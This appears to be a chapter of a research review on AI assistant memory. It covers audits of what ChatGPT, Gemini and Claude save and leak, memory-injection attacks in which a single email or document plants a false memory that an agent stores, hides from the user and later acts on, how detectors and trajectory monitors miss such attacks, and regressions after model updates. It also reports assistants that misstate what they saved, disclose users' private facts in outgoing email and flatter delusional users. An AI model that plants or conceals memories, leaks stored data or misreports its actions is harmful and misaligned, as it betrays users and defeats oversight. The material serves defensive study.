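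What the assistants said they would or wouldn't save was a poor guide to what they kept. Gemini acknowledged saving 82.3% of the pasted facts, but the researchers could find only 44.6% of the attributes in its memory after the chats were deleted. Claude acknowledged saving 21.2%, but 47.0% turned up at least once. The two measures count differently, so the gaps are only approximate.

### Stored facts in outgoing email

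Assistants increasingly act for their users as well as answering them, so a stored fact can reach other people. Jarin and colleagues tested this by connecting Gemini to an email account. They used Gemini because none of the other four assistants would send an email on its own in their tests. The memory and chats were already in place, and the accounts had received the pasted texts. The researchers counted a fact as leaked if it appeared in the email the recipient received but not in the conversation that led to it, because memory was then its only likely source.

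Gemini disclosed the fact in question 31.9% of the time. It disclosed 59 of the 83 attributes to the recipient at least once, including a home address, a mother's maiden name, a student's immigration status, and the medical procedure that followed a miscarriage. It disclosed identifiers less often, about 10% of the time.

The experiment shows that Gemini can put stored facts into an email to someone else. It does not show how often this happens with ordinary requests, such as telling a landlord that the rent will be late, because each prompt was about the attribute that the researchers looked for in the email. The formal letters in the laboratory tests are closer to ordinary requests, but those tests measured writing preferences, not the disclosure of personal facts such as miscarriages.

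The leak matters for users who rely on deletion or a switch, because both affect only what the assistant does afterwards. If Gemini had told Leila's new employer about her allergy in an email, she could delete the memory, the chat and the sent message, but the employer would still have the email.

### What ChatGPT saves about real people

An audit with invented users can plant a fact and look for it later, but its users behave as the researchers imagine. Records donated by real users contain what people actually told ChatGPT and what it saved. They cannot show whether deletion or an off switch works, since nobody deletes anything under controlled conditions, and they do not record which memories shaped a reply. They can test one control, the rule that governs what the assistant saves without being asked.

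Dash and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT had created 96% of saved memories without a user request. They based this on a search of the message before each memory for words such as "remember", "note that", "store" and "save", which found requests behind 84 of the 2,050 memories (4%). The memories came from the 65 donors who had any.

The search can mistake "Save this as a table" for a request to remember because it contains a trigger word, and it can miss "from now on, call me Sam", which is a request without one. The listed terms are all English, while 30 of the 65 people mostly wrote in other languages, so the search may also have missed requests in Italian or German. The true share of unrequested memories could therefore be somewhat below 96%, but only a very large error would change the conclusion that ChatGPT usually saves memories without being asked. Still, 25 people had asked for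 a memory at least once, so many users know of the control and use it occasionally.

The second figure is that 28% of the memories contained personal data as defined by the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data-protection law. This figure is much less certain than the first. The researchers had GPT-4o apply the legal definitions, then labelled 100 memories themselves as a check. The two human labellers agreed with each other 88% of the time but with GPT-4o only 74% of the time, so the true share could be considerably higher or lower than 28%.

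The legal definition covers any information relating to an identifiable person. Read literally, it includes almost everything saved about an account holder, even a preference for short answers. GPT-4o must have applied a narrower definition, so the 28% is best read as a rough share of memories with plainly identifying or private content, such as a name, a job or a place.

The finding most relevant to the controls is that about 7% of the memories contained what the GDPR calls special categories of data, which include health (the most common), religion and sexual orientation. Those memories came from 54% of the participants. OpenAI's rule is that ChatGPT should not save such data unprompted. Seven per cent of 2,050 memories is about 143, but the search found only 84 requests of any kind. Even if every request had concerned a sensitive subject, about 60 sensitive memories would have had no request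 behind them. GPT-4o's labelling errors make the exact number doubtful, but the rule is unlikely to have held in every case.

Of the memories, 52% referred to a mental state. Nearly three quarters of these were classed as "desires", which include preferences and goals, so a note that the user prefers bullet points could count. Some were far more intimate, such as one recording a fear of failure over career decisions. The headline of UNIAN's *ChatGPT складає психологічний профіль кожного користувача*, a Ukrainian news report on the study, claims that ChatGPT compiles a psychological profile of every user, but most of the 52% is less revealing than that. Mint's *ChatGPT may know more about you than you can actually realise* points out that the study looked only at saved entries and did not demonstrate a hidden, continuously updated assessment of anyone.

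Dash and colleagues also conclude that 84% of the memories were grounded in what the user had said. They measured how many of a memory's words also appeared in the user's messages and earlier memories, but most common words will appear somewhere in a long history. Their other test, in which GPT-4o rated the memories, is a better guide. It rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as reasonable inferences, and 9% as having weak support or none. Some of the 9% came from files that the user had uploaded and GPT-4o could not see. In other cases, ChatGPT had inferred too much. When one person asked for bands like Nirvana, it saved "User likes Nirvana." The same kind of mistake would be more harmful if someone asked about a friend's antidepressants and the assistant recorded them as the user's own.

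To help users avoid the problem at the start, the researchers trained smaller models to reword questions so that they no longer reveal anything about the person asking. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes a request for strategies for quitting cannabis. They tested this on about 36 questions, and GPT-4o and two of the researchers judged that nearly all the reworded versions revealed less while the answers stayed much the same. They did not test whether ChatGPT then saved fewer memories. The method does not help when the personal detail is the point of the question, as when Leila wants a lunch that will not make her ill.

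### A larger sample

Garimella, in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, repeated the exercise on 12,112 memories from 766 of the roughly 1,200 people who had donated their ChatGPT records. His donors include people in India, Brazil and Pakistan, whereas nearly all of Dash and colleagues' donors lived in Europe or the United States. He calls the analysis a first pass and cautions that some results may be wrong. GPT-5 labelled the memories, and the analysis took a few hours with AI coding tools and cost less than ten dollars.

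He found signs of an explicit request behind only 0.6% of the memories, compared with 4% in the keyword search. The difference probably arises because GPT-5 was labelling the memory entries, and an entry such as "User is vegetarian" reads the same whether or not the user asked for it to be saved. Both studies found that explicit requests are rare, and the range from 0.6% to 4% is a fair measure of the uncertainty in the exact figure.

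About 65% of the memories recorded nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a way of working. Names appeared in 14.6% and locations in 4.2%. Garimella counted 84 memories (0.7%), belonging to 46 people, as highly sensitive, a category that includes addiction, immigration status, domestic violence and mental-health crises. Dash and colleagues found 7% for special categories of data, but the definitions differ, and a passing mention of a food allergy could count under theirs but not his.

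ChatGPT had saved one student's database username and password in full, apparently from a homework question, and an access token for another person's analytics account. Twenty-three memories were in effect medical records, some with drug names and doses. Garimella notes that OpenAI used to stress in its descriptions of the feature that ChatGPT should not intentionally keep passwords or medical records, but now only warns users that sensitive information may appear in memories. Users who formed their expectations from the earlier wording would have little reason to check again.

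Neither set of records shows how ChatGPT behaves now. UNIAN reports that OpenAI introduced a more advanced memory system in January 2026, after Dash and colleagues collected their data. Researchers could not count the contents of the newer running account in the same way. Both studies examined individual notes, which are the part of ChatGPT's memory that users can most easily inspect and delete.

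Garimella found 703 memories, from more than a quarter of the 766 users, in which ChatGPT had saved identifying information about somebody else, such as a child's name and age, a spouse's employer or what a former partner had done. The people described have no account settings for controlling these memories. If Leila's sister mentions Leila's sesame allergy while planning a family dinner, ChatGPT may save it in the sister's account, where Leila can neither see it nor delete it.

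## Experiments with hostile text aimed at memory

Leila meant no harm when she pasted her mother's email into an assistant, but an outsider can exploit the same weakness deliberately. Suppose someone sends Leila an email that mentions, among other things, that her doctor has ruled out a sesame allergy. Her assistant reads the email and stores the claim as a fact about her. When she asks for a lunch recipe in September, the assistant suggests one with tahini, which is made from sesame. The sender has changed what the assistant remembers about her without logging in to her account or changing her settings.

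In memory injection, outside text such as an email, web page or document causes an assistant to store something the user did not ask it to store. It is a form of prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions planted in material it should only read. An ordinary prompt injection usually stops working when the conversation ends, but a planted memory can reappear in later conversations, where it looks like something the user said.

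### Storage, concealment and later effect

The attack on Leila has to succeed at three stages. The assistant must store the false statement. It must then reply about the inbox without revealing what it stored, because Leila would correct the mistake if she saw it. Weeks later, it must retrieve the statement and act on it.

A defence that checks only the current turn (one message and the reply to it) misses the last stage of the attack. When the email arrives, the assistant adds a line to its notes, as it routinely does. When Leila asks for lunch, the email is no longer in the context. The checker finds an ordinary request and a stored fact in the usual format, and neither looks like an attack.

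An attacker can also delay the change to an assistant's memory until a later turn. Embrace the Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* (2025) describes an attempt to change Gemini's saved information through a document. It reports that Google had generally kept Gemini from using certain sensitive tools while it was processing untrusted text. According to a third-party catalogue entry, PromptRiskDB's *Planting Instructions for Delayed Automatic AI Agent Tool Invocation*, this restriction applied only to the turn in which the untrusted text arrived, so the planted instruction waited for the next one.

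### A single email to a personal agent

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured all three stages in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*. They attacked personal agents, programs that keep long-term notes about their user and can work through email, calendars and files. The best-known agent they tested, the open-source OpenClaw, stores its notes as text files and can check an inbox on request or on a schedule while the user is away.

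Their benchmark, WhisperBench, has 108 cases covering health and safety, money, the accuracy of information, cybersecurity and disruption to the user's affairs. In each case, a real email server delivers several harmless messages and one hostile one. The researchers check whether the false memory reaches the agent's notes and whether the agent's visible reply gives the attack away. They then open a new session and ask a normal question to which the false memory is relevant. For case $i$, let $S_i$, $C_i$ and $E_i$ equal 1 if storage, concealment and later effect succeed, and 0 if they fail. Over $N$ cases,

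$$\text{end-to-end success} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i \, C_i \, E_i$$

so an attack counts only if all three succeed in the same case.

The researchers also built an attacker, MemGhost, a small language model that writes one email meant to plant a given false memory. They trained it on 52 of the cases, using a simulated agent on their own machines. MemGhost gets no feedback from the real target and no second attempt. The table gives results for the other 56 cases.

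| Model | Scheduled check: stored | Scheduled check: all three stages | User's request: stored | User's request: concealed | User's request: all three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.4% | 87.5% | 94.6% | 82.1% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 71.4% | 51.8% | 51.8% | 48.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.9% | 80.4% | 92.9% | 80.4% | 71.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 96.4% | 91.1% | 89.3% | 96.4% | 76.8% |
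| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 96.4% | 75.0% | 96.4% | 51.8% | 42.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 94.6% | 78.6% | 98.2% | 21.4% | 21.4% |

The attack worked more often on scheduled checks, when no user was there to read a reply. MiniMax-M2.5 stored nearly everything, but it tends to print its reasoning into the chat, so users who had asked about their email could usually see what had happened. Zhang and colleagues point out that this protects users, and that models trained to work quietly make an attack easier to hide.

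Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best at refusing. On scheduled checks it stored the false memory in 41 of 56 cases and met the concealment test in 41, and 40 cases passed all three stages. These counts imply that its refusals were also useful, since its reply exposed the attempt in at least 14 of the 15 cases where it stored nothing.

The rates for later effect are probably somewhat inflated, because Zhang and colleagues wrote 200 candidate cases and kept only the 108 in which the false memory changed GPT-5.4's behaviour when placed directly in OpenClaw's notes. An arbitrary falsehood chosen by an attacker might not change behaviour even if it were stored. Even among the selected cases, models sometimes stored a piece of bad cybersecurity advice and later declined to act on it.

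The researchers also tried five older kinds of handwritten prompt injection, with very different results. Neither GPT-5.4 nor Sonnet 4.6 stored anything in any of the 56 cases. A company that tested its agent only against known attacks could have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved.

Results were similar on other agents running GPT-5.4. On scheduled checks, 80.4% of attacks succeeded from start to finish on NanoClaw and 82.1% on Hermes, two agents with different designs. When the researchers replaced the text files with the memory program Mem0, 85.7% succeeded on both OpenClaw and Hermes. But the simulated agent had mostly run on a smaller relative of GPT-5.4, so the results on Claude are better evidence that the emails work on unfamiliar models.

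### Instructions, tags and filters

Zhang and colleagues conclude that prompt instructions, memory filters and content tags reduce injection but do not eliminate it. In their main experiments, they tested other defences. A detector that inspected each incoming email missed 91.6% of the hostile ones. A model trained to ignore instructions in outside text still stored 49.1% of the false memories, but the researchers give no figure for the same model without that training. A program that reviewed the agent's full record of actions missed 93.5% of attacks on OpenClaw and 40.4% of those on an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code toolkit. Several of these percentages match fractions of 107 or 108 cases, so the tests probably included the cases on which MemGhost had trained, which would favour the attacker.

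*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) has the better figures for instructions and tags. The researchers inserted false memories about the user into documents such as news articles, legal filings and code, and tested whether six models would store them. Where possible, they gave each model the instructions and memory tool from its own provider's product. The table covers 500 cases aimed at preferences, beliefs and conversational behaviour. "Plain instruction" means the system instructions told the model not to form memories from outside content. "Refined instruction" is a version that software improved over many rounds. Tags mark outside text as untrusted. The second figure in each pair is for an attack that the researchers developed with access to the defended prompt.

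| Model | No defence | Plain instruction | Refined instruction | Tags | Plain instruction and tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 96.8%, then 93.2% | 0.0%, then 2.6% | 69.6%, then 84.0% | 16.0%, then 26.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 94.6%, then 90.4% | 1.2%, then 15.2% | 4.6%, then 4.8% | 1.8%, then 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 21.0%, then 6.6% | 0.0%, then 0.0% | 0.0%, then 0.0% | 0.0%, then 0.0% |
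| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0.0%, then 0.0% | 0.0%, then 0.0% | 0.0%, then 0.0% | 0.0%, then 0.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 86.6%, then 98.8% | 6.2%, then 64.6% | 4.8%, then 3.2% | 3.4%, then 3.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 89.4%, then 96.6% | 0.4%, then 25.2% | 78.8%, then 67.4% | 68.2%, then 56.4% |

The same plain instruction stopped Gemini from storing any false memories but made almost no difference to GPT-5.4. The refined instruction seemed to nearly solve the problem, but when the attacker adapted, Kimi again stored nearly two thirds of the false memories. Tags protected Kimi and GPT-5.5 but not DeepSeek or GPT-5.4. Neither instruction stopped models from saving what users asked them to save, so a company could add one with little effect on normal use.

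The adapted attack was not always stronger than the original. Against the plain instruction on Sonnet 4.6, it reached 6.6%, versus 21.0% for the original. An attacker could send both, so the higher figure in each pair is the safer guide, though a patient attacker might do better still.

How the provider presents documents and memory tools to the model also affects what it stores. GPT-5.5 stored almost everything in a setup modelled on OpenAI's, but much less in setups modelled on Anthropic's or Google's. A provider may therefore be able to reduce the risk without changing the model.

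### A planted memory that affects one subject

A planted memory does little harm if the assistant never retrieves it. Pulipaka and colleagues had a separate model choose which memories to bring into a new session. It retrieved a planted belief or preference 90% to 95% of the time when the user's question was related to it, and 3% to 8% of the time when the question was unrelated. Once the false memory was in the context, related questions led to the behaviour the attacker wanted in 42% of cases with GPT-5.4 and 85% with DeepSeek V4 Pro. With unrelated questions, the rate was at most 6%.

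Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turned this into a method in *InjecMEM*. The attacker gets a single interaction with the agent and can neither read nor edit its memory. One part of the attacker's text ties the resulting memory record to a chosen subject, such as health, and another pushes the model towards a fixed output whenever the record is retrieved. Most of the tests paired Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that anyone can download, with MemoryOS, which stores past exchanges and searches them by keyword and meaning. The researchers filled the memory with invented conversations on 19 subjects, planted one record, kept adding conversations and asked roughly 50 questions on the target subject. They repeated the process ten times.

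The memory system retrieved the planted record for 61.4% of first questions on its subject, 42.6% of the first ten and 35.4% of the first fifty. For an ordinary paragraph about the subject, the rate fell from 58.1% on the first question to 8.8% by the fiftieth. When the system retrieved the planted record, the model produced the attacker's output 76.6% of the time. Averaged over the three retrieval measures, the attack succeeded at both steps in 35.6% of cases, compared with 18.1% on MemGPT, another memory system. When the memory held real conversations from a public collection of ChatGPT logs, the first question on health triggered the output 46.0% of the time and the first on finance 40.7%.

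The persistence figures come from tests in which the researchers added only conversations on other subjects after the attack. Those conversations compete weakly with the planted record when the user asks about health. If she kept discussing her health, the search would have more alternatives and would probably stop returning the planted record sooner.

Tian and colleagues report that answers on other subjects remain largely unaffected, since searches on those subjects generally don't return the record. This makes the attack harder to notice. Leila could talk to her assistant about work and travel for months without seeing anything odd, and a few general questions about what it remembers might not reveal the false statement either.

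The researchers then tried filters that screened each record as the system retrieved it. Three common detectors of prompt injection lowered the attack's overall success rate from 35.6% to between 26.7% and 29.8%, and blocked fewer than 1% of harmless records. A fourth filter, which rejected text that a small language model predicted poorly, stopped the attack entirely but also rejected 71.8% of harmless records.

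InjecMEM depends on the system storing the original text. An assistant that keeps only summaries would probably lose the part of the record that steers the model, much as summaries dropped most random codes in an earlier test. Summaries preserve plain false statements, such as the one about Leila's doctor, so summarising offers much less protection against the emails in WhisperBench.

### Attempts outside the laboratory

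The clearest evidence of memory injection in everyday use concerns advertising. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct attempts to influence what assistants remember, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries. Many were behind buttons that offered an AI summary of a web page. Clicking one opened the user's own assistant with a prefilled request to summarise the page and remember the company as a source to trust or recommend. All the companies were real businesses, including a security firm, and some prompts promoted health or financial services. Free tools for making such buttons are available.

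Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure how many changed an assistant's memory. It says effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. The count still shows that companies with something to sell consider the method worth trying, and that attackers can try it without the training behind MemGhost.

These links also avoid a common defence, which is to tag web pages and emails as untrusted. The prefilled request enters through the box where the user types, so the software may well treat it as the user's own words.

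Microsoft says it protects Copilot by filtering known attack patterns, separating user instructions from outside content, letting users see and control memories, and monitoring continuously. It also says it could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours, but does not specify which. A filter for known patterns should catch the copied text behind most of these buttons. The handwritten attacks on GPT-5.4 suggest that blocking familiar wording is weak evidence that a filter will block a new attack.

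Zhang and colleagues wrote that they had yet to disclose their findings to the developers of the agents and models, so their results do not reflect any fixes made in response.

### How far the results carry over

In OpenClaw, the model can edit the same files that the software loads into every session, so one successful write can reach every later conversation. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini put their own tools and rules between the model and its stored memory, which could help or hurt their users. Rehberger's 2025 report that outside text could trigger ChatGPT's memory tool shows that those rules have failed before, but one demonstration does not show how often they fail.

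Pulipaka and colleagues took attacks that had already succeeded in their experiments and tried 25 by hand on each of three live websites. The false memory was stored in 24 cases on ChatGPT, 24 on Claude and 22 on Kimi. This confirms that attacks that succeed in the laboratory setup usually work on the real product too. The 96% rate on Claude is not an estimate for fresh attacks, though. In the laboratory, the rates for Sonnet 4.6 were 64.2% for beliefs and preferences and only 6.5% for memories meant to make an agent take some action. The live test measured only storage, not concealment or later effect.

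The studies differ in what they assume an attacker can know or do. A MemGhost attacker needs an email address and the knowledge that its owner uses an agent to read messages. Zhang and colleagues assume the email has reached the inbox, so spam filters and similar checks could stop some attacks earlier. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026), another test of attacks on agents' memories, assumes an attacker who knows the agent's system instructions, memory software and tools, on the grounds that anyone can build a copy of a public product and practise on it. This is a fair point, since an attacker can also open a ChatGPT account and experiment on it, and so is not limited to sending one email without testing it first.

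InjecMEM assumes that the attacker has much more access. Its strongest results require the model's weights, which outsiders do not have for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Steering text optimised for one model family generally failed on another, although the researchers could join several such texts to cover three families. The main experiments also let the attacker speak to the agent directly, which a stranger cannot do with Leila's assistant. Tian and colleagues describe a compromised email tool as another way in. Their attack is therefore a more immediate concern for a company running its own assistant on a downloadable model than for someone using a large commercial product.

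### Controls that fail and controls that still work

A planted memory first weakens the user's ability to know what the assistant has stored. The assistant's reply may not mention the new entry, which may not appear on the memory page or, if it does, looks like the others. Microsoft advises users to delete memories that they do not remember creating. This is hard to do because, as Dash and colleagues found, ChatGPT saves most memories without being asked. Leila would have to check almost the whole list, and she might not suspect an entry saying that she has no allergies unless she read it carefully.

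Leila could add "save nothing unless I ask" to her custom instructions, but none of these studies tested that control. The closest test was the plain instruction in the defence experiments, and GPT-5.4 still stored 96.8% of the false memories. An instruction from a user is unlikely to work better than one from the developer.

It helps more to ask the agent to report what it has checked and done. When Zhang and colleagues added this request on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, attacks that passed all three stages fell from 75.0% to 1.8%. The agent still stored the false memory in 67.9% of cases, so the user learned about the problem but had to remove the entry. The request was less effective with Claude Sonnet 4.6. That model stored the false memory in only 19 of 56 cases, but in 13 of those its report did not make the user aware of it. The method also does not help during scheduled checks, when nobody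 is there to ask.

A chat without memory should block the attack both when a false memory would be saved and when it would be used. If Leila opens a suspicious document in an unpersonalised temporary chat in ChatGPT, the software should save no new memory from it. If she asks for lunch ideas in one, any false statement the assistant stored earlier should stay out of the context. Turning memory off should have a similar effect while it stays off. None of the attack studies tested these settings, so the protection depends on the software working as the provider describes. Her real allergy would also stay out of the context, so she would have to mention it again.

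Deletion works if it reaches the planted entry and every copy. Deleting the email is not enough, because the memory no longer depends on it. Tian and colleagues note that repairing their compromised tool likewise leaves the record in place. Leila would have to delete both the memory and the chat in which the assistant read the email. If she leaves the email in her inbox, an agent that goes through old messages could store the statement again.

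Resetting the whole memory would remove an entry that a user had failed to recognise, but it would also delete everything else the assistant had learned. An OpenClaw user can open the notes on her own computer and check that the entry is gone. A ChatGPT user has to trust the reset, and ChatGPT's results in the audit by Jarin and colleagues are a reason for caution.

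## Comparisons before and after a model update

Leila's settings can also stop working when nobody attacks her assistant and she changes nothing, because providers regularly replace the model that interprets them. Her custom instructions, saved memories and past chats carry over, since they are text that any model can read.

Some systems instead represent a user with numbers trained to work with one model. This kind of personalisation can fail completely when the model changes, because the new model may not be able to use those numbers.

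Users' preferences seem to change more slowly than the models. For the follow-up experiment in *PRISM-X* (2026), people reread descriptions they had written in 2023 of how they wanted AI models to behave. In September 2025, 92% agreed or strongly agreed that the descriptions still reflected their preferences, although the share using such models daily had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%. The 92% figure is probably a slight overestimate, because people may be inclined to agree with their own words. Even so, most instructions written for one model should still express what the user wants after a newer model replaces it.

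A newer model does not always follow user controls better. In the defence tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, moving from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 would have strengthened one safeguard (the tags on untrusted text) and weakened another (the refined instruction). In Ohrimenko's tests, the newer of two small OpenAI models was worse at honouring requests to forget.

### Replacements, silent updates and routing

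An announced replacement is the easiest change to notice. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave two weeks' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It had already removed the model once, around the release of GPT-5, and restored it after some paying users asked for more time to move their work. GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT on 11 March, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, but developers can still use it in their own programs.

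Users can compare how an old and a new model follow the same instructions while both are available. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives GPT-5.5 Instant a readability upgrade* (2026) reports that paying users could still select GPT-4.5 during a 30-day notice period and o3 during a 90-day one. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a setting that lets organisations keep some older models for a limited time.

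A provider can also change a model without changing its name. The Decoder reported on an update to GPT-5.5 Instant that was meant to make replies more natural and reduce long bullet-point lists. A custom instruction such as "no long lists" would then be less necessary, while the new default might conflict with instructions that ask for lists.

OpenAI announced that change. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) use the term silent update for a change to a deployed AI system that materially affects what users see but is not publicly disclosed. The model itself may stay the same, since their examples include changes to the system instructions, the classifiers that screen messages, and the software that retrieves information for the model. If a company altered how its assistant searches old memories, Leila's note about sesame might no longer reach the model, even though the model name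 on her screen stayed the same. Such a change could also break a system-enforced control.

Routing means software chooses which model answers each message. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk et al., 2026) describes a router at OpenAI that moves particularly sensitive conversations to reasoning models. Two replies in the same chat can therefore come from different models, and a preference could be followed in one reply but not the next, without any update in between.

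Routing can also go wrong by accident. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites Anthropic's account of three faults that affected Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025, including routing errors in up to 16% of requests. Developers had not changed their programs.

### What public documents reveal

Abraham and Bucknall examined how much outsiders can learn about changes to AI models. They scored nine companies that offer their own models to developers, using 29 questions about version names, change logs, retirement policies and safety reports. On average, the companies earned 44% of the available points. OpenAI earned 23 out of 37 points and Meta earned 8.

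All nine companies give developers dated or otherwise versioned model names. Companies also use general names, such as gpt-5, that can point to different versions over time. Only two of the nine publish a central list of the version each general name currently points to. DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases.

Eight companies publish release notes, which cover new models and prices well. Far fewer document changes in the behaviour of a model that keeps its name. (Abraham and Bucknall give both three and four as the number that do.)

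Chatbot users get less information than developers. Seven of the companies run both a chatbot and a service for developers, and none discloses which dated version the chatbot is using. Leila can read a product name on her screen, but she can't find out whether today's version is the one she tested last month. Of the seven, only Mistral includes chatbot updates in its notes for developers.

The scorecard measures disclosure, so a low score does not show that a company made unannounced changes. One researcher did the scoring, and a co-author checked whether the evidence supported it. They could not examine system instructions, and they left out routing because no company in the sample reveals in its responses which route a request took. The scorecard therefore omits two of the changes most likely to affect whether an assistant follows a user's preferences.

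More disclosure is technically possible. Replicate, a company that hosts models for others, identifies each version by a code computed from its contents, so a tester can later confirm that nothing has changed. For a consumer assistant, a similar code would also have to cover the system instructions and the memory software. Abraham and Bucknall want companies to log changes to such components within a fixed period.

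Independent testing could make up for some of the missing disclosure, but six of the nine companies restrict it in their terms of service. Cohere prohibits benchmarking outright. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses about competing products, which may not forbid outside tests but could discourage them.

### Different behaviour under the same name

Kirgis and colleagues compared GPT-4o and GPT-5 on the ChatGPT website and through OpenAI's developer interface (API). They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which another model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user who was drawn to conspiracy theories or showed signs of mania. Research assistants marked each reply for four undesirable behaviours, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, and four desirable ones, such as pushing back and suggesting outside help, and rated the strength of each instance from one to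 three. The table gives the average total rating per reply.

| Model and setting | Undesirable behaviour | Desirable behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, developer interface | 12.70 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o, ChatGPT | 7.40 | 2.39 |
| GPT-5, developer interface | 1.95 | 5.05 |
| GPT-5, ChatGPT | 2.26 | 3.22 |

GPT-4o behaved much worse through the developer interface than in ChatGPT, although OpenAI presents the two versions as closely matched. For GPT-5, the gap in undesirable behaviour is well within the margin of error, with only 14 conversations in each row. The GPT-4o result shows that testing through the developer interface can be a poor guide to ChatGPT's behaviour.

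The researchers also compared their October 2025 results from the developer interface with an August run of the same 14 opening prompts. GPT-4o barely changed. GPT-5 showed about ten times as much undesirable as desirable behaviour in August, but by October the proportions had roughly reversed. The August set-up may have differed slightly, but that would probably have affected GPT-4o's results too.

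They tested gpt-5-chat-latest, a name that OpenAI says points to whichever version ChatGPT is currently using. A developer who chooses a name ending in "latest" should expect changes, but ChatGPT users see no such warning.

People write custom instructions about flattery and pushback. Someone who added "don't flatter me" in October might have credited the instruction with an improvement that came from the update. A comparison of settings across versions therefore needs a baseline without the instruction for each version, much as a deletion test needs a baseline in which the system was never told the information. Kirgis and colleagues did not test such instructions. They also did not test memory, because they used temporary chats to keep one conversation from influencing the next.

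Chishti and colleagues studied instructions given within a single request. They mainly propose that companies building on someone else's model write down the behaviour they need and test for it before adopting an update. To try this out, they gave 25 programming prompts to seven Claude models through the website, repeating each three to five times. Several models broke explicit format rules. For example, Haiku 3.5 added explanations when the prompt asked for code only, and Sonnet 4 once wrote JavaScript when the task called for Python. Database and login functions stayed stable across versions, while results for tasks that required structured output changed much more.

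In one case, a database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test on one day and failed a test the next. Chishti and colleagues suspect an unannounced change at Anthropic, but ordinary variation between runs could explain it just as well. They acknowledge that some outputs passed in one run and failed in another. They ran the trial by hand and give no failure rates by model, so the trial shows that the method can find regressions but not how common they are.

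They also cite older research in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. Even working code won't run if there is extra text around it, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that the model had become worse at programming. A change in presentation can break a program that depends on the old format. For Leila, the same kind of change might be a recipe that suddenly comes with three paragraphs of introduction.

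### A better average with some users worse off

A regression is a case that an older model version handled correctly and a newer one does not. Suppose five users each make 20 requests to which a standing preference applies, first with an old model and then with a new one. The invented figures in this table show how many replies followed the preference.

| User | Preference | Old model | New model |
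|---|---|---|---|
| Leila | Never suggest sesame | 20 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Omar | Answer in French | 12 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Priya | No bullet points | 10 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Tom | Use metric units | 15 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Ana | Keep replies under 100 words | 13 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| All users | | 70% | 88% |

A company that looked only at the bottom row would release the new model. Four of the five users would be better off, but Leila would lose the only preference that had always worked, which is also the only one that protects someone's health.

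Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, found this pattern in a different task. They asked successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama to grade how well a passage answers a search query, from 0 to 3, and compared the grades with human ones. The instructions stayed the same and only the model changed. For a query $q$, a passage $d$ and a human grade $y$, a regression occurs when

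$$M_{\text{base}}(q,d) = y \quad \text{and} \quad M_{\text{new}}(q,d) \neq y$$

where $M_{\text{base}}$ is the older version and $M_{\text{new}}$ the newer one. The table shows five upgrades with the simpler of their two sets of instructions. The accuracy figures are averages of the results on two test collections, and the last column follows from the others.

| Upgrade | Older model correct | Newer model correct | Regressions, share of all grades | Share of the older model's correct grades lost |
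|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash | 48% | 49% | 2.3% | about 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.5 Flash Lite | 53% | 58% | 5.7% | about 11% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 23% | 38% | 6.7% | about 29% |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | 59% | 46% | 22.6% | about 38% |
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | 58% | 37% | 28.0% | about 48% |

Llama 3.1 was right far more often than Llama 3, but got wrong more than a quarter of what Llama 3 had got right. The percentages Yu and colleagues report can't be shares of the older model's correct grades, as they describe them, and reading them that way would make the losses look smaller. GPT-5 Mini was right about 21 percentage points less often than GPT-4o Mini, and losing 28% of the older model's correct grades would account for only 16 of those points.

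The effect of an update also depended on the instructions. The researchers' second set asked the model to work through a list of questions before grading. After the upgrade from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash, 11.5% of grades regressed with this set, compared with 4.8% with the simpler set. After the move to GPT-5 Mini, 11.5% regressed with the second set and 28.0% with the simpler one. Detailed instructions are therefore not reliably safer across updates than short ones.

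To find out why newer versions failed, the researchers had Gemini 3.8 Flash compare the written reasoning of older and newer Gemini Flash models. With the simpler instructions, the most common fault was giving too much weight to one detail (31.3%). With the longer instructions, the most common fault was judging slightly relevant passages too harshly (33.3%). Gemini 3.8 Flash belongs to the model family it was judging, and the researchers checked only 50 of its decisions. If the result is right, a newer model can do worse by following an instruction too rigidly, as when Leila's assistant refuses to suggest any restaurant whose menu includes a sesame dish.

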